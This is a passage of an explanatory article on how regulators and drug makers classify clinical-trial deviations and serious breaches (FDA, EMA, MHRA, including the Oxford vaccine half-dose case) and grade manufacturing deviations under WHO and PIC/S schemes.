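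A small dosing error can also be an important deviation without being a serious breach. EFPIA's *Submission of comments on Draft guideline for the notification of serious breaches* (2017), from the European drug industry's trade association, says that late-stage cancer trials often use doses below the highest one that earlier trials found tolerable. EFPIA therefore thought a dose 10 per cent too high was very unlikely to affect a patient's safety. FDA's list of important deviations includes any incorrect dose, however small the error.

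A serious breach can also occur without an important deviation. In one of EMA's examples, a participant was harmed because the protocol contained wrong instructions for giving the drug. Such a protocol might tell staff to dilute a vial with 10 ml of saline when it should say 100 ml. A nurse who used 10 ml would be following the protocol, so there would be no deviation. EMA still calls its example a serious breach because a participant was harmed and those at other sites could be equally at risk.

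A serious breach that is not an important deviation will normally be a breach of the law or of GCP, because a protocol deviation that is likely to have a significant effect also might have one, and so is important by definition. MHRA's list includes examples that need not involve a departure from a protocol. One site destroyed trial files early, in one case only a year after the trial finished and in another while the trial was still running. The list also includes more than 100 safety reports, received by the regulator over three years, that gave incomplete accounts of what had happened.

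A protocol deviation can be a serious breach without being classed as an important deviation if the sponsor's own list of important deviations omits it. To limit the consequences of such gaps, EMA asks sponsors to include every serious breach in the clinical study report, the final report on the trial, whether or not it was also an important deviation.

### Deciding what matters before the trial starts

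The same omission can be important in one trial and trivial in another. A missed liver test matters a great deal if the drug is known to damage livers, but much less if the treatment is a skin cream and the test was routine. EMA's GCP text therefore makes the sponsor responsible for setting trial-specific criteria. According to the ICH answers on study reports, those criteria depend partly on the trial's design, critical procedures, participant protections and planned analysis.

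Sponsors identify critical-to-quality factors, the features of a trial that must be right to protect participants and produce results reliable enough to base decisions on. The idea comes from ICH E8(R1), a general guideline on clinical studies. According to a passage quoted in CenterWatch's *FDA Adopts Revised ICH Guideline on Quality in Clinical Trial Design*, sponsors should identify these factors "at the time of the study design". Under FDA's draft, a deviation is generally important if it could affect a critical-to-quality factor.

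In the heart trial, the walking distance after six months is critical because the result depends on it. Random assignment to the drug or the placebo is also critical, because without it the two groups may differ in other ways. If the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, regular heart tracings are critical to safety. A questionnaire about diet, which the sponsor added out of interest, probably isn't critical. Once the sponsor has decided what is critical, most deviations are easy to classify, so a missed heart tracing counts as important but a missed diet questionnaire doesn't.

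FDA's examples follow the same reasoning:

| Subject | Important | Not important |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Missing a test that monitors safety, or data on a main or secondary outcome | Missing a procedure that serves neither purpose |
| Consent | Failing to obtain informed consent | A signed form with a participant's initial missing from one page |
| Treatment | Wrong drug or dose, or continuing the drug after a participant meets the criteria for stopping | |
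| Entry | Enrolling someone who fails a key criterion meant to define the trial's population | |
| Timing | | A small departure from a visit window |

The agency also counts a deviation as important if staff ignore the randomisation scheme, find out too early which treatment a participant is getting, fail to protect private health information, or give a prohibited medicine that could increase risk.

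Even a slightly late visit matters in some trials. If a trial measures a substance in the blood that falls by half every two days, a sample taken a few days late could be useless, and if that measurement is the main outcome, the sponsor should probably class the lateness as important. EMA makes a similar distinction for serious breaches. It does not want sponsors to report minor departures from visit dates, which are common, but a major departure can qualify as a serious breach if it could affect participants or the data.

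FDA wants the protocol to specify in advance which types of deviation the sponsor will consider important. Investigators then know what to report quickly, and monitors know where to look. Deciding early also reduces the risk of bias, because a sponsor that already knew the results might be tempted to classify inconvenient deviations as minor, or to find important ones among participants who had done badly.

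FDA allows sponsors to update the list as data accumulate. Sponsors should also review the deviations they did not class as important, to see whether their type or number justifies reclassifying them as important, and tell the investigator if they do.

Sponsors can't define serious breaches in advance as fully as they can important deviations. Whether an event is a serious breach depends on how many people it affected, how long it lasted and how much of the trial's data came from those people. EMA therefore says its examples "may" be serious breaches depending on context, and asks sponsors to assess each case individually.

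### Why nobody has to fall ill

Under both tests, a departure can count even if it causes no harm. Under EMA's criteria, a systematic or significant dosing error is a serious breach whether or not any participant has an adverse reaction. In one example, a single participant repeatedly receives too little of the drug, which could allow the disease to return. EMA counts this as serious even if the participant stays well, because the error was systematic and affects the data.

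In its comments on the 2017 draft, the industry group EFPIA proposed replacing "likely to affect" with wording that covered only breaches that did have a significant effect. Such a test would be easier to apply in hindsight, and it would spare regulators reports about errors that had no significant effect. But it could delay the reports that regulators most need. If an entire group of participants has been taking a drug three times a day instead of once, the breach should be reported before their livers fail. EMA was also interpreting a Regulation that already contained the word "likely", so it could hardly have agreed.

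Under MHRA's guidance, a breach that leads to a serious adverse event is a serious breach. A serious adverse event is, roughly, one in which a participant dies, is in danger of dying, needs hospital care or is left with a lasting disability. Many of these events happen without anyone making a mistake, for example because people who join cancer trials are often very ill, and MHRA doesn't want sponsors to treat those as breaches.

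EMA also makes clear that correcting a breach afterwards doesn't cancel it. In one of its examples, a laboratory processed a whole group's blood samples incorrectly, which left the trial unable to measure one of its secondary outcomes. The sponsor solved the statistical problem by recruiting more people. EMA still counts the case as a serious breach, because the additional participants had to take an experimental drug only as a result of the laboratory's mistake.

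Acting before an error reaches participants can keep it from becoming a serious breach. If a refrigerator fails but the site sets the drugs aside before anyone takes them, and a qualified person then shows that they were stable and that neither participants nor data were affected, EMA doesn't consider the temperature excursion a serious breach. It may well be one if participants have already received doses that were unstable or whose stability nobody can verify.

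Two sites could therefore have identical refrigerator failures and report them differently because one caught the problem before the morning clinic. This is reasonable, because participants at that site never took the drug that may have spoiled.

### Three of EMA's examples

One participant took a dose that had expired two days earlier. The drug was still stable, the participant suffered no ill effects and the error happened only once. EMA says this isn't a serious breach. The drug's stability was presumably the deciding factor. An expiry date marks the end of the period for which the manufacturer vouches for a product, and a medicine doesn't usually become useless or dangerous overnight. If this one had, the participant would have escaped harm only by luck, and EMA's position on dosing errors suggests that a lucky outcome shouldn't affect whether a breach is classed as serious.

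It is less clear whether the expired dose was an important deviation. FDA's list includes failing to give the drug as the protocol specifies, and a protocol normally implies that staff will use drugs that are in date. But if stability data show that the dose was as good as any other, it is hard to see how it might significantly affect the participant or the results. A sponsor could settle this beforehand by covering expired drugs in its own list. Either way, the site has to record the event. In a nearly identical example from MHRA, the sponsor also took detailed corrective and preventive action.

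In one case, the protocol excluded anyone whose cancer had spread to the brain and required a CT scan to check. One site was using an older version that didn't require the scan, and it enrolled six of its ten patients without one. EMA considers this a serious breach because the site had not collected necessary safety information, and the data would also be less reliable if most of the patients turned out to be ineligible.

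Having followed their copy of the protocol exactly would not be a defence for the site's staff, because Article 52 refers to the version applicable at the time of the breach. Clear scans at a later date might show that all six patients had been eligible all along. That would help the analysis but would not excuse the breach, because each patient would already have taken an experimental drug without the required check.

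The effect on the data depends on the size of the trial. Six patients of doubtful eligibility would badly damage the data in a trial with ten participants but might hardly matter in one with a thousand. In the larger trial, the case for calling this a serious breach would rest mostly on the risk to the six patients. Failing to apply a key entry criterion is an important deviation in either trial.

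Investigators should tell the sponsor about serious adverse events immediately, unless the protocol exempts a particular kind. In one example, an investigator failed to report one such event and was retrained. EMA doesn't consider this a serious breach if the failure put no other participants at risk and was not part of a persistent or systematic problem.

The first of those conditions matters because safety reports protect people other than the patient they describe. Suppose the event was an unexpected seizure that the drug had probably caused. The sponsor should have reported it to regulators as a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction, but couldn't if it never heard about the seizure. Investigators elsewhere would then have continued to give the drug to people with epilepsy. EMA warns that such an omission could have a significant impact on participants.

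The type of trial also affects how serious a deviation is. In a dose-escalation trial, small groups receive increasing doses, and the sponsor decides after each group whether it is safe to go higher. EMA gives the example of an investigator who wasn't recording all the adverse events in such a trial. If one reaction in a group of three goes unrecorded, the sponsor may raise the dose for the next three people when it should have stopped.

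EMA and MHRA don't always start from the same presumption about whether a deviation is a serious breach. Both consider a site that waited two or three months before giving participants an updated information sheet. EMA classifies this as a serious breach if the problem was systematic or persistent or had a significant impact. MHRA says it is not a serious breach if it wasn't systematic or persistent and caused no harm, but is one if, for example, the sheet contained key safety information. The conditions are almost the same, but a sponsor that knew little about the consequences might get different impressions from the two documents.

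### Who tells whom

The table shows how reporting differs by class. The American entries on deviations come from FDA's draft and are mostly recommendations, whereas the seven-day deadlines are law.

| Class | Who tells whom | When | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: important deviation | Investigator tells the sponsor | By the deadline the sponsor has set | Sponsor corrects the problem, and may close a site that can't comply |
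| | Investigator tells the IRB | On identifying it, where possible | IRB reviews the effect on participants and the trial |
| | Sponsor tells FDA | In the clinical study report | FDA may decide that the data are unreliable |
| US: other deviation | Investigator tells the sponsor, which includes it in the data for FDA | For example, at the next monitoring visit | Sponsor may reclassify it |
| US: serious breach | No such class | | |
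| EU and UK: important deviation | Investigator documents and explains it; sponsor includes it in the study report | During the trial, then at the end | Investigator takes steps to prevent a recurrence |
| EU and UK: other deviation | Investigator documents it | During the trial | Corrective action where appropriate |
| EU: serious breach | Investigator or contractor tells the sponsor | Immediately | Sponsor assesses it |
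| | Sponsor tells the member states concerned | Without undue delay, and within 7 days of becoming aware of the breach | Inspection, changes to the trial, suspension or withdrawal of its authorisation |
| UK: serious breach | Investigator or contractor tells the sponsor | Promptly | Sponsor assesses it |
| | Sponsor tells MHRA in writing | Within 7 days of becoming aware of the breach | Further questions, inspection, suspension or enforcement |

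British sponsors must also tell the research ethics committee about a serious breach. In the EU, sponsors report breaches through the Clinical Trials Information System, a shared online database.

American and European regulators can therefore learn of the same dosing error at very different times. A European authority should hear about a serious error within days. FDA may not see it until the sponsor applies for a licence, perhaps years later, although the IRB should know much sooner. FDA can learn of the error earlier if it contributed to a serious and unexpected reaction, because sponsors must report such reactions during the trial and FDA wants them to mention any deviation that contributed.

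In the application, sponsors should supplement the study report with a list of every participant who had an important deviation, arranged by site. They should also submit a dataset of all deviations that marks the ones they considered important. FDA's reviewers can then see which deviations a sponsor thought too minor to discuss and judge whether it was right.

### When the seven days begin

The European and British seven-day deadlines start when the sponsor becomes aware of the breach. If a nurse discovers a dosing error on 1 June and the sponsor first hears of it on 5 June, the sponsor has until 12 June. A slow site can therefore delay a notice without the sponsor missing its deadline. EMA tries to prevent this by asking sponsors to require immediate reporting in their contracts and to give investigators an email address and telephone number that work at all times. If the sponsor has delegated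 notification to another company, MHRA applies the seven-day deadline to that company.

The date when a sponsor became aware of a serious breach is harder to determine if the first message only suggests that something is wrong. The sponsor may need to check dosing records or request stability data before it can tell whether a serious breach occurred. EFPIA argued that sponsors could not report within seven days of the first suspicion and that the period should begin once the sponsor had confirmed a reportable breach. It also worried that a shorter period would produce many notices about events that turned out not to be serious.

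EMA's final text seems to support EFPIA only in part. It confirms that sponsors have to report serious breaches, not suspected ones, but adds that confirming a breach shouldn't extend the seven-day deadline. A sponsor whose evidence points to a serious breach should report it and investigate at the same time or afterwards. The exception is suspected fraud, which EMA expects sponsors to report even before they have proof.

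MHRA is slightly more flexible. It wants the sponsor to notify it before investigating further when the evidence is "clear and unequivocal". In other cases it accepts that the sponsor may have to investigate first, and expects it to meet the seven-day deadline "as closely as possible". A British sponsor that needed nine days to obtain a crucial test result could probably justify the delay. It would need a record of what it did each day, because MHRA's inspectors review such delays and may treat them as noncompliance.

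Both regulators accept an initial report from a sponsor that hasn't finished investigating, as long as the report gives a timetable for the rest. In one British example, a sponsor told MHRA that an investigator abroad had been enrolling people who did not meet the entry criteria. Later information showed that this had not affected British participants or the trial's scientific value, so MHRA concluded that it wasn't a serious breach.

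If a contractor that handles notification decisions thinks a breach is serious but the sponsor doesn't, EMA wants a record of both positions and of the sponsor's reasons for not notifying. If investigators believe a sponsor has wrongly failed to report a breach, MHRA advises them to consider reporting it themselves and to consider whether they should continue with the trial.

### What regulators do with a notice

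An MHRA inspector reviews each notice and may simply log it for a future inspection. If the notice is incomplete, the inspector can ask for more information or for a better plan to prevent recurrence. More worrying cases can lead to an immediate inspection or referral to the team that can suspend or end the trial. The inspector can also refer doctors to their professional body and, in critical cases, begin a process that may end in a criminal investigation.

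EU countries have similar options. They can leave the sponsor to carry out its corrective plan under their supervision, inspect the site, require changes to the trial, or suspend or revoke its authorisation. Unless immediate action is needed, they must first ask for the sponsor's opinion, which is due within seven days. They also publish the breach and their assessment of it, and EFPIA had been concerned about how this would affect personal data and commercial secrets.

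The possible consequences and publication give sponsors some reason not to report serious breaches. Regulators counter this by letting inspectors who find an unreported serious breach record the failure to report as a separate finding. MHRA also forbids sponsors to use notices to punish sites or manage their performance. Investigators would be less willing to report their own mistakes if they feared being named in a notice whenever they displeased a sponsor.

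### The half dose in the Oxford vaccine trial

In 2020 the University of Oxford was testing the COVID-19 vaccine it had developed and licensed to AstraZeneca. Some participants in the British trial received about half the intended dose in their first injection. Oxford specified the dose as the number of particles of the harmless modified virus in the vaccine. A contract manufacturer had measured one batch with a genetic test. Oxford measured the same batch by how much light it absorbed and got a figure about twice as high, because another ingredient interfered with the measurement. Oxford relied on its own figure, so each injection contained too little vaccine.

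Oxford said in November 2020 that it had discussed the lower dose with the regulator when it discovered the problem, and that the two had agreed to test both doses. Researchers kept the half-dose participants as a separate group, gave them a full second dose and gave later recruits two full doses.

Merryn Voysey and colleagues published the interim results in *The Lancet* in December 2020, combining the British trial with one in Brazil. Of the people who had received two full doses, 27 of 4,440 developed symptomatic COVID-19, compared with 71 of 4,455 controls, an efficacy of 62 per cent. In the half-dose group, 3 of 1,367 developed it, compared with 30 of 1,374 controls, an efficacy of 90 per cent. The combined efficacy estimate was 70 per cent.

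The half dose was clearly an important deviation under the ICH definition. In a trial testing whether a vaccine works, the dose is among the factors most critical to quality, and a wrong dose could affect the result. The definition doesn't depend on fault, so the deviation would be important even if nobody at the vaccination sites did anything wrong.

It is less clear whether the half dose was also a serious breach. The British test was the same in 2020 as it is now, and MHRA guidance from that July gave sponsors the same seven days to report one. The safety argument for calling it a serious breach is weak, because half a dose was unlikely to be more dangerous than a full one. It might have protected people less well, but the control group had no protection from COVID-19 at all.

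The argument from scientific value is stronger. MHRA asks how much of the data a breach affected, how much those data contribute to the main analysis and what would happen if the sponsor left them out. The half-dose group and its controls accounted for 2,741 of the 11,636 people in the interim analysis, or just under a quarter, and 33 of the 131 cases of COVID-19. Leaving them out would have lowered the headline efficacy from 70 to 62 per cent. When Oxford found the error, it couldn't have known how many cases each group would produce, which weakens any argument that the remaining 98 were enough for a useful estimate and that the full-dose groups could still answer the original question. Judged on what the sponsor could have known at the time, a systematic dosing error affecting more than a thousand people seems to meet the test.

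The agreed plan made the half-dose group a legitimate part of the trial from then on, so the full second doses followed the amended protocol. It didn't change the classification of the first injections, which had departed from the protocol in force when staff gave them. The half dose seemed to have worked better, but that was an accident and didn't affect the classification either.

Later evidence made the half dose's apparent advantage less convincing. Nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, and its members had generally waited longer for their second injection. MHRA authorised two full doses, rather than a half dose followed by a full one, on 30 December 2020. EMA did the same in January 2021, and its efficacy estimate of about 60 per cent came from people who had received the standard regimen. In February 2021 Voysey and colleagues reported that two full doses had an efficacy of 81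 per cent when given at least twelve weeks apart, but only 55 per cent when the gap was under six weeks. The longer wait may therefore explain much of the apparent advantage. The researchers couldn't cleanly separate the effect of the wait from that of the smaller dose because the trial hadn't randomly assigned people to half or full first doses.

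## Critical, major and minor departures in manufacturing

The wrong dose in the Oxford trial began with a faulty measurement of a vaccine batch. Manufacturing has its own severity grades, usually "critical", "major" and "minor". Companies use them to grade the deviations they record themselves, while inspectors use them to grade the deficiencies they find on visits.

### Deviations and deficiencies

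A manufacturing deviation is usually a single event, such as a dryer running too hot one day. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, defines a deficiency as the "non-fulfilment of a requirement", which could be a single lapse or a fault in how the whole factory works. Inspectors in many countries grade deficiencies with the help of PI 040-1, a guidance document from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S, 2019), a network of medicines inspectorates.

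A serious deviation does not always lead to a deficiency. Suppose a glass vial shatters on a filling line and splinters may have fallen into the open vials nearby. The company grades the deviation as critical because a splinter could injure a patient. It destroys the vials, traces the breakage to a worn guide rail and replaces the rail. An inspector who later reads the file may find no deficiency.

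A harmless deviation can also reveal a serious deficiency. A cream mixed for twelve minutes instead of ten may still be good. But if an inspector asks for the deviation report and learns that the factory has no reliable way to record deviations, the inspector can cite an inadequate deviation system, which PIC/S lists as an example of a major deficiency.

Some deficiencies involve no deviation. One of the critical examples is a factory with no master batch documents, where operators have no instructions to depart from.

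According to *A global Approach to Classification of GMP Deficiencies?*, an article on the GMP Compliance website, every EU member state classifies deficiencies as critical, major or other, but the US FDA doesn't use such a system.

### What the rules leave to the company

The EU's GMP guide has no severity scale for a company's own deviations. The European Commission's *Chapter 1 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013) requires companies to record and investigate "any significant deviations" and to include them in the regular review of each product, but it doesn't define "significant". The requirement is stricter for the laboratory, where companies must record and investigate any deviation in sampling, inspection or testing. This makes sense because a faulty test can mislead the quality unit about every batch it is used on.

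The equivalent word for active ingredients is "critical". Under FDA's *Q7A Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2001), the American edition of ICH Q7, companies should document and explain every deviation but need to investigate only the critical ones. Q7's glossary applies "critical" to any step, condition or test that must stay within set limits for the ingredient to meet its specification. A critical deviation is therefore presumably one that involves such a step, condition or test, whether or not it could hurt a patient. If an ingredient may contain at most 0.5 per cent water and a dryer that stops early leaves 0.7 per cent, the deviation seems critical, although the company may be able to dry the material again. On a scale that reserves "critical" for danger to patients, it would probably be major.

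The EU chapter is under revision, but the new version may not settle what "significant" means. PIC/S and the European Commission invited comments on a draft until 3 December 2025 (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 1*, 2025), and PIC/S had announced no final text by mid-November 2026. The draft, PIC/S's *Chapter 1*, still doesn't define the word, though it adds that companies should manage and minimise subjectivity when they judge risks.

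Companies therefore write their own scales. *Criticality classifications of deviations* (Kern and Schneider, 2020), by two pharmacists at the drug maker Merck KGaA, describes consistent grading into minor, major and critical as a constant challenge. It recommends written rules, so that the grade doesn't depend on which member of the quality department or which Qualified Person handles the case. A company can write these rules from scratch or adapt a published scheme, such as the World Health Organization's decision tree for vaccine makers or the PIC/S classes for inspectors.

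### The WHO decision tree

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses vaccines before United Nations agencies buy them, a procedure called prequalification. WHO (2013) listed guidance for vaccine manufacturers, including a document on handling deviations and quality risk management that was then in preparation. The document's decision tree sorts events into incidents and minor, major and critical deviations.

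When someone notices an unusual event, the company asks whether the event could affect the product's quality or the way the process runs, and whether it conflicts with an approved procedure or specification. If both answers are no, the event is only an incident. For example, if a lift gets stuck for ten minutes with an empty trolley inside, the company can record it and take no further action.

If either answer is yes, the event is a deviation. WHO's concept of a deviation is therefore slightly broader than a departure from an approved document. For example, rain leaking through the roof beside an open tank could affect the product even if no written instruction mentions rain.

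The company then asks whether the deviation affects any of three things:

- a quality attribute, which is a property such as potency or sterility
- a critical process parameter, which is a setting that must stay within limits to protect those properties
- equipment or an instrument that is critical to the process or its control

A deviation that affects none of them is minor. One of WHO's examples is a warehouse failing to use the raw materials with the earliest expiry date first.

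If the deviation does affect one of them, the company classifies it as major if it is unlikely to harm patients, staff or the environment, and as critical if harm is highly probable. WHO's examples of major deviations include starting production without line clearance, the check that nothing from the previous product remains on the line. Its examples of critical deviations include using an active ingredient that has expired or that the company had already rejected.

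These definitions leave a gap, because a one-in-five chance of harm is neither unlikely nor highly probable. A cautious company would classify such cases as critical, and WHO's examples give some support for doing so. They include the use of an expired ingredient, which may well be unreliable but won't necessarily hurt anyone, so WHO seems to apply "highly probable" fairly loosely. EMA applies "likely" in much the same way in its examples of serious breaches.

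A company makes much of the judgement before any deviation occurs, when it lists the parameters it considers critical. A stirrer that runs too fast is at least a major deviation if stirring speed is on the list, and usually a minor one if it isn't. As with critical-to-quality factors in trials, deciding early reduces the risk of bias. But a company can record fewer major deviations by keeping the list short, so a reviewer needs to examine the list as well as the grades.

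### The inspectors' classes

PI 040-1 took effect on 1 January 2019. It isn't binding, because inspectors also take account of the context and the site's history. Some countries have adapted it for their own use, as in the Drug Regulatory Authority of Pakistan's *Guidelines on Categorization of GMP Deficiencies* (2023). The PIC/S definitions are, in shortened form:

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
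| Critical | Has produced, or creates a significant risk of producing, a product that is harmful to a human or animal patient, or that could leave a harmful residue in a food-producing animal |
| Major | Is not critical, but has produced or may produce a product that breaches its marketing authorisation or specification, fails to ensure that required controls work, seriously departs from the manufacturing licence, or shows a failure in batch release |
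| Other | Departs from GMP but fits neither class above, or the inspector has too little information to place it higher |

Fraud and falsification are also classed as critical. Several related deficiencies can together count as a single deficiency of a higher class. An inspector can also mention a small one-off discrepancy as a comment without formally calling it a deficiency.

The threshold for "critical" is lower here than in the WHO tree. For example, if one vial in fifty might contain bacteria, most people would call the risk to patients significant, but few would call harm to any particular patient highly probable.

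TGA warns manufacturers that it does not consider deficiencies classed as "other" to be minor, and it wants them to find out how far the problem extends. Suppose an inspector finds that two pages are missing from a cleaning log. Someone may have mislaid the pages, or nobody may have cleaned the equipment that week. The inspector might choose "other" for lack of evidence, and the company would then have to establish what happened.

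Kern and Schneider recommend the PIC/S classes as a basis for a company's own scale, and treat "minor" as another name for "other". The classes carry over fairly well, since most manufacturing deviations are also departures from GMP. But a company has less excuse than an inspector for giving a deviation the lowest grade for lack of information, because the inspector has to leave after a few days, while the company can open the equipment, interview the operators and test the product. A company that borrows the scale would do better to leave a deviation ungraded, or grade it provisionally as major, until it knows more.

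### Unapproved deviations from instructions

PIC/S and TGA both list unapproved deviations from instructions as an example of a major deficiency. An accidental deviation can hardly be approved beforehand, but Chapter 5 of the EU's GMP guide suggests that approval can come afterwards, as a decision that the company can accept what happened. Under that chapter, companies should avoid deviations as far as possible and, if one occurs, have a competent person approve it in writing, with the quality control department involved where appropriate.

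Suppose the dryer runs at 58 °C when the batch record calls for 55 °C. If the operator reports it and the quality unit concludes in writing that the granules are unharmed, the deviation counts as approved. If the operator says nothing and the batch goes on to the tablet press, an inspector who spots the temperature on the dryer's printout could cite a major deficiency. The granules are the same in both cases, but in the second, nobody with the authority to stop the batch had a chance to consider whether the heat had damaged it.

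PIC/S also classes unapproved or undocumented changes to the master batch record as major. If a production manager quietly changed 55 °C to 58 °C in the master record, running the dryer at 58 °C would no longer deviate from it, but inspectors could still cite the change.

### Moving up or down a level

An inspector first checks for clear evidence that the deficiency is critical. If there is none, the inspector evaluates the deficiency in detail and gives it an initial class. The inspector can then raise or lower that class by one level if anything about the case increases or reduces the risk.

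Factors that increase risk include a high-risk product and management that failed to take prudent steps to protect patients. Recurring or related deficiencies can also receive a higher classification. Factors that reduce risk include a low-risk product, a second system that guards against the fault, and action by the manufacturer, such as a CAPA plan.

None of these factors automatically changes a deficiency's class. An inspector should raise a deficiency to critical only if it then meets the intent of the definition of "critical", and the same applies to other changes of class. In practice, the inspector can first grade the type of fault and then consider where it happened, so a deficiency may meet the definition only at the second step. Grossly inadequate air filtration, for example, is major for medicines in general, but PIC/S calls it critical for sterile ones.

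PIC/S classifies products as high-risk or low-risk by how susceptible they are to contamination, for example by microbes or chemicals, during manufacture or shelf life. The definition doesn't mention the strength of the drug or the health of the people who take it. A dry tablet containing a tiny amount of a powerful heart drug might count as low-risk because bacteria rarely grow in it, even though poor mixing could put a dangerous dose in some tablets.

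Other parts of the guidance partly make up for this. Failing to validate a critical process, that is, to show by testing that it works reliably, is normally a major deficiency, but it can be critical for low-dose, high-potency products. Inspectors should also keep a deficiency in the critical class if it still meets that definition, even when the product is low-risk. PIC/S wants inspectorates to consider separately the effect on vulnerable groups, such as children, and to take it into account when deciding on measures such as a recall.

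A second system can lower the class of a fault if it reliably stops the fault from causing harm. In a PIC/S example, a factory stores printed packaging in such disorder that staff could pick up the wrong cartons. A patient might then get a medicine with another product's name and dose on the box. But a validated camera system on the packaging line checks every package. The inspector can treat this system as a risk-reducing factor, because a wrong carton would reach a patient only if the system also missed it.

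The camera is good protection because it checks every package and the company has shown that it works. A supervisor who looked at one carton in a hundred would miss most isolated mix-ups. But the camera protects only against the faults it checks for. If it reads only the code on the carton, it can catch the wrong carton but not the wrong tablets inside the right one, so it shouldn't lower the class of a deficiency in the factory's tablet storage.

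PIC/S wants inspectors to consider products already on the market before they downgrade a critical deficiency. A camera installed in June cannot correct errors in packages that left the factory in May. Inspectors should be careful about CAPA plans for the same reason. Even a good plan to tidy the store next month will not stop staff from picking up the wrong carton until the company carries it out.

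### Severity, probability and judgement

The WHO and PIC/S schemes both depend on estimates of risk. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) explains how companies and regulators should make such estimates. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. People assessing a risk should ask what might go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

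It helps to assess likelihood and severity separately. A slight discolouration may affect every tablet in a batch and hurt nobody, while a contaminated injection may be very rare but fatal. A single grade for each event hides this difference, so the deviation report should give the reasons as well as the grade. Q9(R1) doesn't set cut-offs between minor, major and critical, so a company that follows the guideline carefully still has to decide how much risk to accept in each class.

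ICH also counts damage to health from a shortage as harm. If a factory is the only supplier of an antidote, destroying a doubtful batch may endanger patients too. The risk of a shortage affects what the company should do with the batch, but it doesn't make the original fault less serious. ICH doesn't allow companies to use risk management to justify a practice that the rules would otherwise forbid.

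PharmTech's *Shining a Light on the Long Shadow of Subjectivity in Quality* lists high levels of subjectivity in risk assessments among the four problems that the guideline's revision addressed. According to the revised text, subjectivity comes from bias, differing perceptions of risk, poorly defined questions and badly designed scoring scales, and it cannot be eliminated completely.

The last two causes are the easiest to fix. The question "Is the late filtration a problem?" is vague, so two competent people may answer it differently if one is thinking about bacteria and the other about the licence. A much better question is "Could bacteria have released enough toxin to give a patient a fever?", because a laboratory can help to answer it. Similarly, if a form offers "low", "medium" and "high" without defining them, one manager may call a one-in-a-hundred chance low and another may call it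 medium. ICH advises defining such words in as much detail as possible. For example, a company could write that "low" means fewer than one affected batch in a thousand.

Bias is harder to deal with. The people who grade a deviation often know that a high grade will delay the batch, and some may have approved the process that failed. Fixed rules help, and ICH recognises decisions based on rules or limits that a company has set in advance from what it already knew about the risk. The WHO decision tree partly works this way, since the list of critical parameters determines whether many deviations are minor. Its final question, about the likelihood of harm, still requires judgement.

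### Should catching a fault lower its class?

Some risk assessment methods include detectability as a third factor, alongside probability and severity. Q9(R1) doesn't require this, but it explains that detection controls matter because they can reduce the probability of harm. Suppose one package in 10,000 has the wrong carton and a camera misses one in 1,000 of those. One package in ten million then reaches a patient in the wrong carton. The camera makes this a thousand times less likely without making the consequences for that patient any less severe.

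Kern and Schneider read the PIC/S definition of "critical" as covering any deviation that produces a batch that would endanger patients, even if the company's own controls catch it. The wording supports them, because it refers to a deficiency that "has produced" a harmful product and doesn't require anyone to have sold it. The camera example doesn't contradict this reading, although it seems to. The deficiency there is the untidy store, which only creates a risk of mix-ups, whereas in Kern and Schneider's case the harmful batch already exists.

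EMA's leniency towards a trial site that catches a refrigerator failure in time doesn't contradict this. It applies only if the drugs prove stable, whereas Kern and Schneider are discussing a batch that was dangerous.

Their position is reasonable for most factory deviations. A dangerous batch can't hurt anyone once the quality unit has rejected it, and the company can take this into account when deciding whether to recall anything. But the fault that made the batch dangerous may remain. If the company lowers the grade because a test caught the problem, it is relying on the same test to catch the next one, and a test on a handful of vials could easily miss it.

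The argument is weaker when a control checks every unit for the fault in question. A packaging machine may reject hundreds of blister packs a day because a tablet is missing. Finding and removing such packs is part of the approved process, so opening a critical deviation for each one would be absurd, even if the missing tablet were a vital medicine. The company should worry if the number of rejects jumps or the machine lets an incomplete pack through.

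### A late filtration

Manufacturers can't sterilise some injectable medicines with heat, because it would destroy them. Instead they push the solution through a filter with pores too small for bacteria to pass. The solution often waits in a tank first, and the batch record limits the wait because any bacteria in the tank may multiply. More bacteria put more strain on the filter. Some bacteria also leave behind endotoxins, fragments of their cell walls that can pass through the filter and cause fever and shock.

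Suppose the limit is eight hours, but a pump breaks and the company filters the solution after 14 hours. Bacteria that double every two hours would then be eight times as numerous as at the limit. American manufacturing rules allow a company to accept a missed time limit if the delay doesn't compromise the quality of the product, but the company must justify and document the delay.

Suppose this happens to two products, and that the eight-hour limit is part of the registered process for both. One is a protein solution without a preservative, in which bacteria grow well. The other is a drug dissolved mostly in alcohol, in which they hardly grow. In PIC/S terms, the protein solution is a high-risk product and the alcohol solution is a low-risk one.

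Under the WHO tree, both events are deviations because they broke a written limit. The protein's holding time is surely a critical process parameter, so that deviation is at least major. Whether it is critical depends on how likely it is to harm patients, which the company may not know until the laboratory has counted the bacteria and measured the endotoxins. The company may have decided during development that the alcohol solution's holding time isn't critical. In that case, the deviation is minor, provided it affects no quality attribute.

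A company using the PIC/S classes would probably start with "major" for both products, since each batch may fail to comply with its marketing authorisation. It would then adjust the class for product risk. The protein's long wait with an unknown number of bacteria could well pose a significant risk of harm, which would raise the class to "critical". The company could lower the class for the alcohol solution to "other".

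| Situation | WHO tree | PIC/S classes |
|---|---|---|
| Protein, no test results yet | Major or critical, depending on how the company fills the gap between "unlikely" and "highly probable" | Critical, if the risk of harm is significant |
| Protein, bacteria and endotoxins within limits | Major | Major |
| Protein, dangerous level of endotoxins, batch destroyed | Critical, or major if the company takes the destruction into account | Critical, on Kern and Schneider's reading |
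| Alcohol solution, holding time not a critical parameter | Minor | Other |
| Alcohol solution, holding time listed as critical | Major | Other |

The schemes differ most clearly in the last row. Some companies may list the holding time as critical for every product they filter, because one rule for the whole factory is easier to follow. Under the WHO tree, filtering the alcohol solution late is then at least a major deviation, however unlikely bacteria are to survive in it. The PIC/S procedure lets the company take account of the alcohol after choosing the initial class. The WHO result seems stricter than the risk justifies, but it gives a manager less room to argue for a lower class.

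With the protein, the schemes differ in how they treat uncertainty. "Significant risk" covers a batch that might be dangerous, so the PIC/S classes allow a high grade before the test results arrive. A company that took "highly probable" literally would wait for evidence of contamination before calling the deviation critical. That could be a mistake if the laboratory needs several days to grow the bacteria and the factory keeps using the same pump for other batches.

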